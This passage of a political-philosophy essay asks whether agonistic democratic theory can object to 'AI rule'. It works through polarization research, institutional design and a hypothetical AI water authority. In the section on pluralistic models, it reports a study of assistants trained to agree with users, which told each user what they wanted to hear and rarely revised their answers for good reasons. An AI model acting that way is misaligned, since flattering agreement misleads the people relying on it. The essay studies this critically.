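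The nine-country experiment seems to point the other way. Another third of its respondents read that the two camps have very little in common and wrote down at least three differences. They did not become more hostile, and in several countries they became slightly warmer toward the other camp. The researchers suggest that thinking about opponents in detail may make them seem more human. The two results may be compatible, since a policy dispute has winners and losers, unlike a list of differences. The farmers' union can describe how townspeople live without feeling threatened, but it would feel threatened by a proposal to cut the farms to 30 units.

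Another way to lower hostility between parties might be to give their supporters a common opponent, which resembles the left populism that Mouffe now recommends. A video tested in the megastudy presented the super-rich as a common enemy of most Democrats and Republicans. It reduced hostility between the parties by less than 2 points, one of the weakest effects among the treatments that worked. The researchers did not report whether the video made people more hostile to the rich.

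Over longer periods, Mouffe has some support from *Opponents not enemies*, which tested agonistic theory on 24 European countries between 1999 and 2017. The theory predicts that conflict helps democracy when opponents respect each other and harms it when they see each other as moral enemies. Polarization between parties was associated with better democratic quality, and polarization in society with worse quality and less trust in institutions. But polarization among political elites strongly predicted a decline in democratic quality, partly because leaders exploited hostility between citizens. Mouffe therefore needs party leaders who will sharpen their disagreements without exploiting that hostility, even when doing so would win votes.

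These are associations, so they do not show that clearer party differences improved democracy. Healthy democracies may give new and unusual parties more room to compete. Differences between parties are also an imperfect sign of mutual respect, because parties can differ greatly and despise each other.

*Affective polarization and coalition signals* lists higher turnout among the positive consequences of polarization, and surveys often find that hostile people are more likely to vote. But in the nine-country experiment, people whose hostility fell were no less likely to say that they would vote. Hostility and voting may go together because strong interest in politics leads to both. If so, democracies could reduce hostility without lowering turnout. The experiment measured only intentions, though, and a brief exercise may not affect a settled habit of voting.

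On this evidence, more distinct party programmes probably raise hostility somewhat, though nobody has measured well by how much. That increase seems tolerable where voters have no real choice and leaders accept defeat. Mouffe's advice is much riskier where hostility is already high and leaders benefit from it. She could reply that she was advising European countries where voters lacked a real choice, but some of those countries now also have high hostility and leaders who benefit from it.

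### Agonism as a diagnosis

Manon Westphal, who elsewhere criticizes agonists for neglecting how conflicts escalate, thinks agonism can explain what is wrong with affective polarization. In *Polarization, Agonism and the Crisis of Democracy*, she says the problem is that opponents become less willing to treat each other as adversaries and start to see each other as enemies. She argues that agonists can design institutions that make politicians follow the rules of fair conflict. They can also recommend forms of dialogue that change how opponents relate to each other without trying to end their disagreement.

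This is a good reply to anyone who thinks agonists welcome every kind of polarization. An agonist can say that the farmers and the townspeople are entitled to disagree about the river forever, but that something has gone wrong when either group wants to bar the other from the hearing. The diagnosis also fits Connolly's idea of agonistic respect, which is meant to restrain hostility, and it does not require anyone to pursue consensus.

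But the thermometer does not measure whether people treat their opponents as adversaries rather than enemies. One farmer might rate the city's party at 5 and still defend its right to stand for election, while another might rate it at 45 and gladly cancel the election if the city were about to win. By Mouffe's test, only the second farmer treats the party as an enemy, although the first gives it the lower rating. The American experiments suggest that feelings toward a party are separate from support for democratic rules, since they made people warmer without making them more protective of those rules.

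Lena Röllicke, a political scientist, tries to connect the two fields more carefully. *Enemies or Adversaries?* examines types of dislike and how each bears on democracy, and *From agonism to antagonism?* uses interviews with polarized people to separate political dislike from social dislike. Someone may object strongly to what the other party would do in government but be happy to have its supporters as neighbours, and agonists should worry less about that person than about someone who would deny those supporters a vote.

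If agonists adopted that standard, the most relevant result would be the nine-country finding on the disliked party's right to contest elections. Thinking about similarities for a few minutes made people slightly more willing to treat opponents as adversaries, without requiring them to give up any of their political views. This supports Westphal's hope that relationships can improve while disagreements continue, but it does not show that agonistic institutions would produce the improvement, because the exercise was only a writing task.

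### From hostility to AI rule

Research on affective polarization weakens the belief that sharper contest between parties is safe as long as everyone officially accepts democracy. Mouffe holds something close to that belief, so she would have to revise her view much more than Connolly would. The evidence does not refute the agonist case against AI rule, which does not depend on conflict being harmless.

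The evidence also doesn't directly support AI rule, because all these experiments studied people who live under elected governments. An AI water authority might reduce hostility by ending the contest for control of the river. But farmers whose share fell from 70 units to 50 could still hate the townspeople who benefited, and refuse to hire them or have dinner with them.

One treatment in the megastudy suggests that people do not necessarily become friendlier when they have less to fear from an election. Participants were told that their own party dominated American politics and would continue to do so, which should have made the other party seem less threatening. Their hostility did not fall, and their support for undemocratic practices rose. The comparison with AI rule is loose, because neither side would dominate under an AI authority.

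The nine-country study also suggests that hostility makes people less willing to let their opponents compete for power. AI rule could not repair this political harm. If an AI authority ended the competition for power over the river, the farmers and the townspeople could no longer exclude each other from that power, but only because neither group would have any.

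## Whether agonists can specify institutions

Premise 3 of the agonist case requires rulers to keep settlements open to challenge, which takes hearings, votes and appeals. Critics complain of an "institutional deficit", by which they mean that agonists seldom say which institutions they want or how these should work, and give no rule for ending a dispute when a decision is due. The missing institutions are easier to supply, because agonists can borrow them from other theories, but the lack of a rule is a deeper problem, since agonists value continuing contest and so have no obvious reason to end a dispute.

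### What Mouffe offers

Mouffe defends institutions. She told Pablo Ouziel that agonistic democracy is unthinkable without parties, because a divided society needs a way to represent its divisions. She thinks that people who want to replace parties with direct democracy imagine a people with a single voice. She criticized the Indignados, who occupied Spanish city squares in 2011, for refusing to vote in their assemblies on the grounds that a vote would divide them. She also doubts that a movement can transform a society while staying outside the state.

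Mouffe gives few details beyond this. Wallaschek (2017), in *Chantal Mouffe und die Institutionenfrage*, finds that she uses the word "institution" for things as different as the International Monetary Fund and the separation of church and state. She writes that institutions should be agonistic but does not explain what that would involve. She might reply that she studies the nature of political conflict and leaves the facts of politics to other researchers. Wallaschek rejects this defence because Mouffe relies on institutions to turn enemies into adversaries, so she needs to explain how they do it.

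He would fill the gap with a Marxist theory of the state that goes back to Nicos Poulantzas, in which institutions are products of a shifting balance of forces. On this view, a water board whose engineers all come from farming families is already a party to the conflict, even if its rules are fair.

Mouffe's advice to parties doesn't describe institutions either. In Verso's interview *Chantal Mouffe*, she recalls wanting to restore the boundary between left and right when she published *On the Political* in 2005. Ten years later, she was calling for a left populism. Both are strategies for winning power, and neither specifies which decisions a parliament may delegate. Westphal, in *Agonaler Pluralismus, Populismus und die Konturen einer realistischen Demokratietheorie*, agrees that Mouffe's agonism engaged too little with the real settings of democratic politics. She thinks Mouffe's later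 book on left populism does better because it starts from a diagnosis of actual conditions.

*Can agonism be institutionalised?* (Lowndes and Paxton, 2018) collects several similar criticisms of other agonists. Iris Marion Young objected to Connolly's abstractness, and Nathalie Karagiannis and Peter Wagner asked how David Owen's ancient Greek model could work today. Ed Wingenbach called the institutional recommendations of both Connolly and Mouffe "frustratingly shallow".

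### Democracy as interruption

The problem is worse for radical democrats who think of democracy as a rare interruption of ordinary government. Rancière thinks politics happens only when people whom the social order does not count insist on being counted, and he calls everything else "police". The American theorist Sheldon Wolin called democracy "fugitive". He thought it existed in brief episodes of common action, and that turning it into a settled form of government weakened it. On either view, good design could not make the region's water board democratic.

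Rancière does allow that one police order can be much better than another. He thinks an order is better the more often demands for equality have disrupted it. But this criterion ranks orders by their history, so it gives little guidance to a region setting up a new board.

Kautz's *Defizit oder Desiderat?* (2022) reviews two German essay collections on this problem. Steffen Herrmann and Matthias Flatscher, who edited one of them, think the charge of an institutional deficit applies mainly to French-speaking theorists of exception and resistance, and less to English-speaking agonists. They put Mouffe in the first group, while Westphal, who edited the other collection, counts her as an agonist.

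Some contributors try to repair this institutional deficit. Herrmann proposes a tribunate, loosely modelled on the officials who defended the common people of ancient Rome. Its members would oversee parliamentary debate and ensure that opponents really answered each other. Kautz points out that Habermas gives a similar task to constitutional courts, although the tribunes would step in while parliament was still making a law. He also notes that Herrmann can define the standard the tribunes should enforce only by referring back to political practice.

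Oliver Flügel-Martinsen and Franziska Martinsen think radical democrats should not try to specify institutions. In their view, theorists should show that existing institutions could have been different, and they overestimate themselves when they design new ones. This position is coherent but too weak to support the case against AI rule, because an elected assembly could also have been different. To conclude that the water authority is illegitimate, a critic has to say what it lacks that some other arrangement would have.

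### Attempts at repair

Lowndes and Paxton start from the suspicion that "agonistic institution" is a contradiction in terms, because institutions limit contest and agonists want everything to stay open to it. They reply that this suspicion rests on an outdated picture of institutions as fixed and orderly. They prefer "critical institutionalism", a school that began with research on how communities govern natural resources. On this account, institutions are settlements of power that last only because people keep acting on them, and people constantly bend and reinterpret the rules.

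They also find existing practices that suit each kind of agonism. Owen wants citizens to rank values together, and residents of Porto Alegre in Brazil did something like this when they ranked priorities for the city's budget. Mouffe's followers might combine the clear choice of a referendum with a citizens' assembly, like the one where 161 people discussed electoral reform in British Columbia in 2004. The 2016 Brexit referendum offered a clear choice but lacked a respectful contest, and hate crimes rose by 41% in the month after it. For Connolly and Tully, the closest match is a truth and reconciliation commission, where people from opposing sides tell their stories and listen to each other without having to agree.

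Lowndes and Paxton then turn from particular institutions to the way people design them. They want the process to have five characteristics.

- *Processual*: the process matters as much as the result, because people work out what they value by arguing about the rules.
- *Collective*: many kinds of people take part, with random selection and payments to bring in those who would otherwise stay away.
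- *Contextual*: designers adapt local arrangements instead of importing "best practice", and they try more schemes than they need so that some can fail.
- *Contestable*: elections come often, leaders rotate, and facilitators encourage personal stories as well as expert evidence.
- *Provisional*: nobody expects a final version, and temporary experiments are welcome.

The river region might follow these principles by trying different schemes on different tributaries, paying the eel fishers to attend, and reviewing everything after one season. This is specific enough to rule out an AI authority whose weights nobody can change.

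Provisional rules have a drawback that Lowndes and Paxton underrate. Porto Alegre never wrote its participatory budget into municipal law, and they approve because this let people restructure or abandon it. It also meant that residents had no legal guarantee, and the city government suspended the process in 2017. Weak groups often want rules that are hard to change, because strong groups are better at changing them. Lowndes and Paxton also leave open who may take part and what to do about people who refuse to respect their opponents, which brings back the problem of who counts as an adversary.

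Paxton had earlier tested three agonistic discussion formats on real people for her doctoral thesis, *Agonistic Democracy and the Challenges of Diversity* (2014). She based one format on Owen's ideas, one on Mouffe's, and one on Connolly's and Tully's, and studied the participants through questionnaires, video and observers' notes. She concluded that Owen's format encouraged unity, Mouffe's revived passions, and Connolly and Tully's improved how people with conflicting views dealt with each other. She proposes an "agonistic day" that begins with an adversarial contest, moves on to sharing views and ends with a joint decision. Her later book, *Agonistic Democracy*, also draws on experiments with deliberative innovations to work out how to institutionalize agonism.

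All three of the thesis's formats were agonistic, so its results cannot show that an agonistic forum works better than a deliberative one. The results for each format are also separate, so they don't show what happens when people go through all three in sequence. If August is right that conflict makes groups unite against their opponents, starting the day with conflict could make it harder for people to share views later.

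Wingenbach argued in 2011 that agonists should adopt the political liberalism of John Rawls, while treating its principles as open to revision. This supplies the missing institutions, because Rawls's theory includes a constitution, courts and elections. Lowndes and Paxton object that Wingenbach's framework leaves too little room for contest. The proposal is also embarrassing for agonists who have spent decades attacking Rawls, since it suggests that they mainly want citizens to take a different attitude to the same institutions. That attitude could still make a practical difference. For example, people who regard irrigation rights as a settlement that somebody won are more likely to give those rights an expiry date.

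Westphal's answer to the deficit is less demanding of agonists. According to Kautz, she holds that agonism's openness rules out only the search for a single best set of institutions, and that agonists can still use their principles to criticize and improve particular ones. Westphal does this for assemblies of ordinary citizens in *Assessing the Agonistic Potentials of Citizens’ Assemblies*. She criticizes their random selection of members, their narrow focus on information and fair argument, and the freedom governments usually have to pick only the recommendations they like.

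Arithmetic supports the first of these criticisms. If eel fishers make up 1% of the region, the chance that a random assembly of 40 people includes none of them is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The region could reserve seats for them, but then somebody must decide which groups deserve them. Westphal's method identifies a fault and a possible remedy, which is as much as most democratic theories achieve, but it does not remove such disputes.

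### When a decision is due

Better forums don't determine when an argument should end. Suppose the farms lie upstream and keep taking 70 units until someone decides otherwise. That leaves the city and the wetland 15 units each, when an equal proportional cut would give them 25. They each lose 10 units for every month the discussion continues, so the farmers can keep their larger share by prolonging it. Contest without a deadline favours whoever benefits from the existing arrangement, and agonists in particular should object to that.

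Mouffe does have the beginnings of a rule. In openDemocracy's *Left populism over years*, an interviewer recalls that she approvingly quoted Elias Canetti, who compared parliamentary parties to armies that have renounced killing. Canetti thought that a vote settles a matter because the losers give up the fight, and that nobody really believes the majority must be wiser. On this view, which fits agonism well, the region can count votes without pretending to have found the right answer.

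But Mouffe does not say who may call the vote or how soon the losers may demand another. Farmers would not know what to plant if the shares could be reopened every month, and if the losers had to wait thirty years, the shares would come to seem natural. The region might impose equal cuts while people argue, hold a vote before planting, and keep the result until harvest unless a large petition forces an earlier review. Agonism permits such rules and gives a reason to have both a deadline and a way to reopen the decision, but the dates have to be based on when farmers plant and harvest.

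Compromise is another way to end a dispute, but agonists have been wary of it. Westphal's *Agonistic Compromise* describes their fears that it disguises divisions, discourages political passion and weakens competition between rival projects. She argues that compromise need not have these effects, and that under some conditions it serves agonists' own aims. Under others, she thinks opponents may do more for democracy by competing and refusing concessions.

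The river example shows why the conditions matter. The farmers demand 70 units for the farms and 15 each for the city and the wetland, while the city and the conservationists demand 30, 35 and 35. Halfway between these is 50, 25 and 25, the same result as an equal proportional cut. If the region announces this as "the efficient allocation", it hides the dispute. It could instead publish both demands beside the result and state what each side gave up. Everyone could then see that the conflict continues, and the losers would have a record to use next year.

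But suppose the farmers had opened by demanding 90 units, leaving the city and the wetland 5 each. The halfway point would move to 60, 20 and 20. Splitting the difference rewards people who exaggerate, so the city would do better to refuse and force a vote. Compromise also cannot replace a decision rule, because someone has to decide what happens when talks fail. If the farms would then keep 70 units, the farmers have little reason to concede anything.

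### Courts, central banks and the water authority

Courts, central banks and regulators also take disputed choices out of daily politics. A central bank that raises interest rates to slow inflation puts some people out of work, and no calculation shows how many jobs lower inflation is worth. Critics can therefore say that the case against AI rule is too broad, because it also applies to these bodies. If agonists condemn all of them, their objection is not specific to AI, and if they tolerate some, they need a criterion that separates those from AI rule.

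Mouffe cannot comfortably condemn them all because, as Wallaschek notes, she wants to preserve the separation of powers. Rancière could, since he already calls ordinary administration "police". But then an AI authority would be one more police order, and he would need another reason to think it worse than a government ministry.

Suppose that five hydrologists run the water authority. A former government appointed them for life, they choose the weights in private, and no elected body can change their decisions. When they retire, an AI takes over with the same weights and announces the same shares. The farmers have no say under either arrangement. Anyone who objects only to the AI must therefore be objecting to something other than the loss of contest. Agonists should object to both arrangements and explain why some other unelected bodies are acceptable.

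Reversibility is one possible criterion, and it makes more sense to apply it to the power to decide than to the effects of a decision. Effects are hard to judge this way because next year's water may not revive a dead wetland, and an elected assembly can destroy a wetland too. A legal right for voters to take back the power to decide may not be enough. If the region dismisses the hydrologists, it can hire others, but if it dismisses the AI after twenty years, it may find that nobody still knows how to run the river. The region could prevent this by paying a few people to stay in practice, so the criterion does not rule out every AI authority, though it does give voters something definite to check.

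Agonists could also ask whether an elected body can set the authority's aims and overrule it. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the Treasury can direct the Bank's monetary policy in extreme circumstances. The European Central Bank chose its own numerical target, and its treaty mandate can change only if every member state agrees. This criterion gives agonists a stronger complaint about the European bank, which seems right.

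Courts are a harder case. Canadian legislatures can override certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time. Agonists may like the time limit, but the rights overridden could be those of a permanent minority. When a court protects people's ability to vote and protest, a majority that overrules it closes the political contest. Agonists can therefore accept courts that are hard to overrule, as long as those courts protect everyone's standing to object. This argument does not extend to the water authority, which divides a scarce good and does not protect people's right to dispute the division.

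A third criterion is that office-holders must answer in public. An assembly can summon the hydrologists, question them and, if the law allows, dismiss them. An AI could answer far more questions, perhaps more accurately. But it is unclear how a system with no office or reputation to lose could take the responsibility that Mouffe demands of whoever ends a deliberation. A minister could take responsibility for the AI's decisions if the minister could also change them. Used alone, this criterion would rule out too many institutions, since juries usually give no reasons and judges keep their posts after unpopular rulings.

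These criteria are all meant to limit blind deference. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to institutions that expect citizens to defer blindly to other people's decisions. She directs this objection at rule by experts and by randomly chosen citizens, so it is not specific to machines. Deference becomes less blind when voters choose a body's aims, can see someone question it and can have its mistakes corrected.

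| Body | Who sets its aims | Who can overrule it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Elected government | The Treasury in extreme circumstances, or Parliament by changing the law | The governor, before Parliament |
| European Central Bank | A treaty, which the bank interprets | All member states together, by changing the treaty | The president, before the European Parliament |
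| Five hydrologists | The hydrologists | No elected body | The hydrologists, if they choose to |
| AI water authority | Whoever set the weights | No elected body | Nobody |

The AI authority does worst, but only slightly worse than the hydrologists. A single AI authority is therefore open to much the same objection as a human board with the same powers. Agonists should accept this and drop any suggestion that taking a choice out of daily politics is always illegitimate.

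Agonists have a stronger case against AI rule across a whole government. People can tolerate an independent central bank partly because the government around it remains open to challenge. If AI systems also made the binding decisions on taxes, policing and electoral boundaries, no elected body would be left to overrule them. A hundred boards of human experts could create the same problem, but their members would quarrel, retire and need replacing, which would give outsiders repeated chances to intervene. One AI system could do the work of all hundred boards without these interruptions.

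The criteria can also favour an AI. If an elected assembly set the water authority's weights, could overturn its rulings and made sure that people could still run the river without it, the authority would pass tests that the five hydrologists fail.

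## Whether AI rule must treat ends as settled

An assembly that set the water authority's weights would choose the ends and leave the AI to choose the means. If that division works, premise 4 of the agonist case is false, because AI rule would not have to treat ends as settled or present its decisions as correct. Agonists could save the premise by refusing to call this AI rule, but the premise would then be true only by definition and would give nobody a reason to object to the binding water shares the AI would still issue every month.

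### Where the division leaks

The proposal resembles the usual picture of parliaments and civil servants. Citizens decide what the river is for, and the AI, which is better at hydrology, calculates how much water each user gets. Problems arise when someone turns the citizens' decision into numbers. Suppose the assembly decides that the farms matter about as much as the city and the wetland together. The AI needs an exact weight for each of the three, and a way to measure how well each is doing.

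Let the benefit to each user be the percentage it receives of its normal water, which is 70 units for the farms and 35 each for the city and the wetland. The weights add up to 1, and the city and the wetland always have equal weights. If the farms' weight is 0.51, the other two weigh 0.245 each, and a plan that gives the farms all 70 units scores

0.51 × 100 + 0.245 × 42.9 + 0.245 × 42.9 = 72.0

The table gives scores for the three ways of dividing a drought year's 100 units. The last column uses the same weights as the first, but the AI measures the wetland by its breeding birds instead of its water.

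| Farms / city / wetland | Farms' weight 0.51 | Farms' weight 0.49 | Farms' weight 0.51, birds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 15 / 15 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 66.4 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| 30 / 35 / 35 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 70.9 |

Lowering the farms' weight by 0.02 reduces their water by 40 units. The three plans tie at exactly 0.5, so even a tiny change in the weight determines which plan is chosen, and "about as much" is compatible with both weights. Adding more plans would not help, because an AI that could choose any division, without giving anyone more than their normal water, would still give the farms 70 units at the higher weight and 30 at the lower.

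For the bird count, the wetland is assumed to keep 60% of its breeding pairs on 25 units of water but only 20% on 15, because nests fail when the reed beds dry out. The farms then lose the same 40 units, even though nobody has changed the weights. Water received and the number of breeding pairs are both reasonable measures of "wetland health", and the assembly never voted on either.

The example is extreme because it treats every unit of water as equally valuable to its user. If each benefit instead rose with the logarithm of the water received, the first units would count most. The best shares would then be the weights multiplied by 100, and lowering the farms' weight from 0.51 to 0.49 would reduce their share by only 2 units. But somebody has to choose between the linear and logarithmic assumptions, and at a weight of 0.51 that choice changes the farms' share by 19 units. Crop trials could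 help establish how the farms' benefit rises with water, but no trial shows whether the last heron in the wetland matters less than the first.

Outside specialists often make these choices. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that such specialists make substantive policy decisions without the authorization that public institutions have. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring system for pretrial detention in the United States, which gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over a decision that had belonged to the state.

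Consulting the public more widely does not automatically close the gap. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses "ontological flattening" to mean turning a disputed idea into a fixed category or measure that appears neutral and cannot be contested. One example is a two-year project with 30 community organizations on AI-generated images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Majority voting then turned people's comparisons of images into training targets. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, but still rated many pairs as neutral. Mushkani points out that a neutral rating can record a real trade-off or disagreement, which is lost when the rating is forced into a preference.

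Mushkani accepts simplification when its scope is limited, its designers explain it and keep a record of dissent, and the people it affects can revise it or appeal. A wetland index could meet those conditions, but only if the conservationists could reopen the choice of index as well as complain about their share.

Means can also matter in themselves. The AI might find that the cheapest way to save water is to close forty small farms and leave the large ones alone, or to fit household meters that can shut off the supply remotely. Citizens who voted for "efficient saving" may discover only then that they care about small farms or dislike remote shut-offs, so they cannot choose their ends once, in advance.

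Human officials choose indexes and curves too, usually with less scrutiny. An AI at least makes it easier to find where these choices affect the result, since it can repeat the calculation thousands of times with different weights and measures. The region could require it to return a decision to the assembly whenever a reasonable change reverses the result. In this drought the whole question would go back to the assembly, while in a year when one plan won under nearly every weighting, the AI could proceed. People would still have to argue about which changes are reasonable, but they would be arguing in public about a choice that decides who gets water.

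### Votes, expiry dates and rival systems

The region could vote on the weights every winter, which would meet Mouffe's demand that losers be able to fight again and give parties something definite to disagree about. If the region averages everyone's answers, a farmer who wants a weight of 0.55 has reason to answer 1. Using the median answer removes this incentive, because exaggerating in the direction you already favour does not move the median. This works for a single weight, but with three users, two weights can vary independently, so opinions no longer lie along one line and majority cycles can return.

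A vote on weights also leaves out anything that has not been given a weight. The eel fishers cannot win a larger share if nobody listed them as users. Honig and Connolly would notice this, since they want people to unsettle the categories as well as the priorities. Even if the fishers are listed, they can still lose the vote every winter.

If the authority's powers lapse every three years unless the assembly renews them, its defenders have to make the case for the weights again. This answers Mouffe's complaint that settlements come to seem natural. People may need this prompting. Stone and Mittelstadt cite research suggesting that the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to reconsider its legitimacy.

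But the value of the expiry date depends on what takes over when the powers lapse. If the old irrigation rights revive, the farmers have a strong reason to block renewal. If nothing takes over, the assembly will renew the powers without reviewing them, because nobody will risk a month without water. Cutting everyone's water by the same proportion would be a safer fallback. Even then, an expiry date doesn't protect anyone before it arrives, and three years without enough water can destroy a fishery.

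Another design gives the opposition its own AI systems. Public money could pay for each party, and for groups without seats, to run a system on the data the authority uses. Conservationists could use theirs to show that counting birds reverses the result, and farmers could use theirs to challenge the bird count. This comes closer than a vote to the real alternatives Mouffe wants, because rivals can challenge the measures and the list of options too. The public would also see more than one answer.

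Debate between rival AI systems would do less to satisfy perfectionists such as David Owen, because people who leave the arguing to machines may get worse at it. The systems could also share blind spots if they all ran on the same underlying model, and the authority could ignore even a strong critique if it had no duty to respond.

A right to public justification would create that duty. *Beyond transparency* (2025), in the *Journal of Politics*, argues that the two usual ways of explaining an algorithm's decisions both create problematic relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed their result, for instance that a farmer would have received more water with drip irrigation. Transparency gives them information about how the system works. In the river region, the farmer would learn how to satisfy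 the rule but not why it exists, and would need to hire somebody to read the code.

The article proposes that governments justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics, so that people can see who is responsible for its benefits and burdens. This is close to Mouffe's demand that whoever ends a deliberation take responsibility for the choice. An official who says "The majority voted for this weight in January, and the minister chose the bird count" gives such a justification without pretending that the result is correct. However, the losers need a remedy such as a vote, an appeal or an expiry date, as well as an argument. Otherwise the authority can justify the same shares forever.

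### Models that give several answers

Some researchers try to keep disagreement open within AI systems through pluralistic alignment, which means designing them to respond to several legitimate perspectives instead of giving one preferred answer. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, discuss three forms of pluralistic alignment that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024.

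- *Overton pluralism* presents a range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public treats as acceptable at a given time. When someone asks how to divide the river, the model sets out all three plans and the case for each.
- *Steerable pluralism* lets users or institutions direct the model towards particular values. A conservation group could ask for the best plan for someone who puts wildlife first.
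- *Distributional pluralism* matches the spread of opinion in a population. If half the region prefers equal cuts, about half the model's answers do too.

Unlike a single optimized answer, Overton pluralism meets the demand that alternatives stay visible. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Ratto and colleagues note that this boundary is hard to draw. It is the same boundary that agonists draw between adversary and enemy, applied to a model's answers.

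Steerable pluralism helps adversaries develop their own positions, so it would suit the opposition's systems. It does not address how power is distributed, because everyone can steer the advice they get, but only whoever controls the water authority can decide where the water goes.

With distributional pluralism, the designers must choose which population to represent. Opinion among voters in the region may differ from opinion among all river users, including people downstream. Copying the existing spread of opinion can also reproduce the inequalities that shaped it. Ratto and colleagues would therefore weight contributions by expertise and fairness as well as by how common they are, and they accept that this requires policy choices. Someone must then decide how much each criterion counts, which raises the problem of the weights again.

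A model can be pluralistic overall and still hide disagreement from each user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes how this happens when training rewards an assistant for agreeing with its users. The assistant tells the farmer that the farms deserve the water and the conservationist that the wetland does, so its answers look diverse when taken together. A small test of two models, both since superseded, found that they followed users' opinions on disputed questions and scored poorly on revising their answers for good reasons. An agonist should dislike this more than open bias, because neither user faces any opposition.

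A simpler limit on AI rule is that an authority can release the water only once, whereas an adviser can give three answers. The authority could draw lots weighted by support, so that a plan with 20% support would win one drought in five on average. A permanent minority would then win sometimes, which majority voting does not guarantee. But a lottery gives no reasons that people could dispute, and farmers could not plan for its results.

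Mushkani distinguishes *outcome pluralism*, a variety of answers, from *procedural pluralism*, in which the people affected have authority over the categories, the evidence, how views are combined and later revisions. Agonists need procedural pluralism, so a system that gives one blunt answer but lets voters change its weights comes closer to what they want than a system that gives many thoughtful answers but has weights voters cannot change.

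### Opacity and moral achievement

A region that combined votes, expiry dates, funded rivals and a duty to justify would have AI rule that didn't treat ends as settled. Premise 4 is therefore false as a claim about what AI rule *must* do, though it is still a fair prediction of what happens if nobody builds these safeguards. Rejecting all AI rule requires another argument, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

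Mikhail Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* undermines the most familiar objection to rule by algorithm, Danaher's argument from opacity. Volkov argues that opacity is wrong because of duties that bind officials but seem not to bind algorithms. Volkov concludes that the standards people apply to human governments apply with less force to algorithms, and that opponents of rule by algorithm need new grounds.

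But people install these systems and keep them running. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between the people subject to a decision and those who design, deploy or use the system that makes it. A council that hands control of the river to a system it cannot explain may breach its own duty to give reasons, whether or not the system has such a duty. Volkov's argument is strongest where no human controls the system. In that case nobody owes the public an answer, which sounds more like an objection to AI rule than a defence of it.

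Sean Donahue offers a new objection to epistocracy in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*. Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions, and AI epistocracy is rule by an AI that is more likely to do so than any humans, alone or together. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy fail against the AI version. For example, one might object that a ruling class of graduates would favour other graduates, but an AI has no class of its own to favour.

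Donahue's Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose the region's voters, many of them farmers, decide to leave the wetland its full 35 units during a drought. The region has then done something admirable. It would only have complied if an AI had ordered the same division, even though the birds would do just as well.

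This objection does not depend on agonism, since it would apply even if every political question had a correct answer, the AI always found it, and nobody disagreed. It resembles the perfectionist version of premise 3, except that perfectionists care about citizens' capacities, while Donahue cares about what citizens accomplish together.

The eel fishers might reply that they care more about having water than about their neighbours' moral record. A people that can act well can also act badly, and those who suffer when it does are often not the ones who made the choice. Donahue identifies a real loss, but would need further argument to show that it makes AI rule illegitimate and is not just a drawback.

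Much also depends on what counts as "adequate" opportunity. A people might achieve something by creating a just AI authority, but a single founding vote leaves later generations little to add. It might achieve a good deal by revising the weights every year. So the designs that weaken premise 4 also weaken Donahue's objection.

### Albania's virtual minister

Public purchasing looks like a case where everyone already agrees on the end, since hardly anyone defends rigged tenders. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that had started as a chatbot on the government's services website. He promised tenders entirely free of corruption. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the legal scholar Michael Livermore discusses the plan as it then stood, under which an AI would select all government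 suppliers, for contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year.

Livermore thinks using algorithms for public purchasing may be defensible in Albania, given its problem with corruption, but he denies that purchasing is purely technical. Steering a contract to a relative is corrupt, but awarding contracts to an emerging community may help bring it into the political system, and an algorithm may not be able to tell the two apart. Local control of contracts also lets people build alliances against the governing coalition. One could object that people can always describe patronage in flattering terms. Even so, someone has to decide which favours are corrupt, and forbidding all of them is one such decision.

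Rama's figures suggest that the government has more than one end. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* in November 2026, he said that the share of procedures without competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. He also said that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of Albanian contracts, compared with 46% in the European Union. The first figure concerns fair competition and the second who gets public money. A perfectly honest system that always bought from the cheapest supplier might give large firms much more of the money.

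Diella does not yet govern anything. In the same speech, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new purchasing system. He expects Diella to oversee work such as technical specifications and the evaluation of bids, but the government says humans will keep making the decisions. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* still called Diella a "virtual minister" that month, when Diella presented the new model by video. Although the ministerial title suggests AI rule, the job is administrative support, so the case has not tested premise 4. It also has not given the opposition a rival system, because the 83 AI assistants that Rama announced for members of parliament in October 2025 would all connect to Diella.

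Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the director and deputy director, but as of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the tenders in question. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. These are allegations, but they show why agreement on an end is not enough. Using an AI to evaluate bids moves discretion from the officials who judged them to the people who build the system and write the specifications, and suppliers need a safe way to challenge those people too.

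### Whether the system accepts being overruled

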